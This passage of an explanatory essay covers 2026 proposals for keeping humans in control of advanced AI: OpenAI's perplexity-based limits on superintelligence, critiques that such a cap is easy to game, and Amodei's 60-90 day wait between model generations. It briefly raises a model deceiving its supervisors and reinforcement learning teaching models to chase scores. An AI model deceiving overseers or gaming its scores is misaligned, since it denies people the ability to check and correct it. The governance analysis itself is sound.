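Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks concern particular tasks, so they fit the distinction he drew. The exception is his remark about an economy run by AI, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He had presented that economy only as a possibility, though. The claim about Anthropic's employees comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't tell how many employees hold this view.

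The distinction between doing tasks and governing is clear for a self-driving car, whose passenger still chooses the destination, but less clear for a welfare office. An AI system there might start by sorting applications, then decide the easy ones, and eventually decide nearly all of them because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. It would then be deciding who could pay the rent, although nobody had voted to let AI govern. A more useful test might be whether people could take the job back, which requires that some of them still know how to do it.

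Many people in the industry apparently expect humans to lose control to AI, though they don't want this to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". He says in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that people agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. An employee of a major laboratory told Teslo that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. This expectation could help bring about the loss of control, since people who consider an outcome inevitable have little reason to prevent it.

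### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's leaders have changed their emphasis. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might require something like a global surveillance regime. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

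Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its developers' aims, if it were far beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

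The proposal leaves out the hardest details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but if companies can raise a limit themselves, its strictness depends on what evidence they require before raising it.

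To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, favours the measure because he thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict and that other methods mainly put it to use.

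Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. He also thinks perplexity is easy to game. A developer near the limit could, for example, train a model to predict the test text slightly worse without making it any worse at research. He adds that a limit on perplexity would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Christiano fears teaches models to pursue scores.

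Some evidence suggests that AI could keep improving under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore slow progress by roughly half at most. The leading companies' private models could behave differently, and they would probably improve faster than this if a cap led developers to put all their effort into other methods.

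Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure, machines passed the human level years before they could do most office work. A limit "relative to people" would need another test to connect the score with what people can understand and control.

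### Waiting before the next model

Amodei would limit the pace of development instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block dangerous training, but he opposes a general pause.

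The wait would matter most if progress became very fast. If a company takes three months to produce a new generation of AI, adding two or three months to each cycle makes it five or six months long, which cuts the rate of new generations by 40% to 50%. If automating AI research had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would cut the rate by 67% to 75%. Generations would always arrive at least two or three months apart, however quickly the machines worked.

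Two or three months could be enough to discover that a model deceives its supervisors, but perhaps not to work out why and fix it. The rule would need to let evaluators extend the wait when they found a serious problem. Someone would also have to define a "much stronger" model, or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company invented a powerful method and then slowed down for safety, a rival that had stolen the method could continue. He estimates that fixing security would take at least several months, and possibly six to 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If he is right, a 90-day wait that began after such a method existed would be too short to secure it. Companies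 would then need to improve their security before building the models the wait is meant to control.
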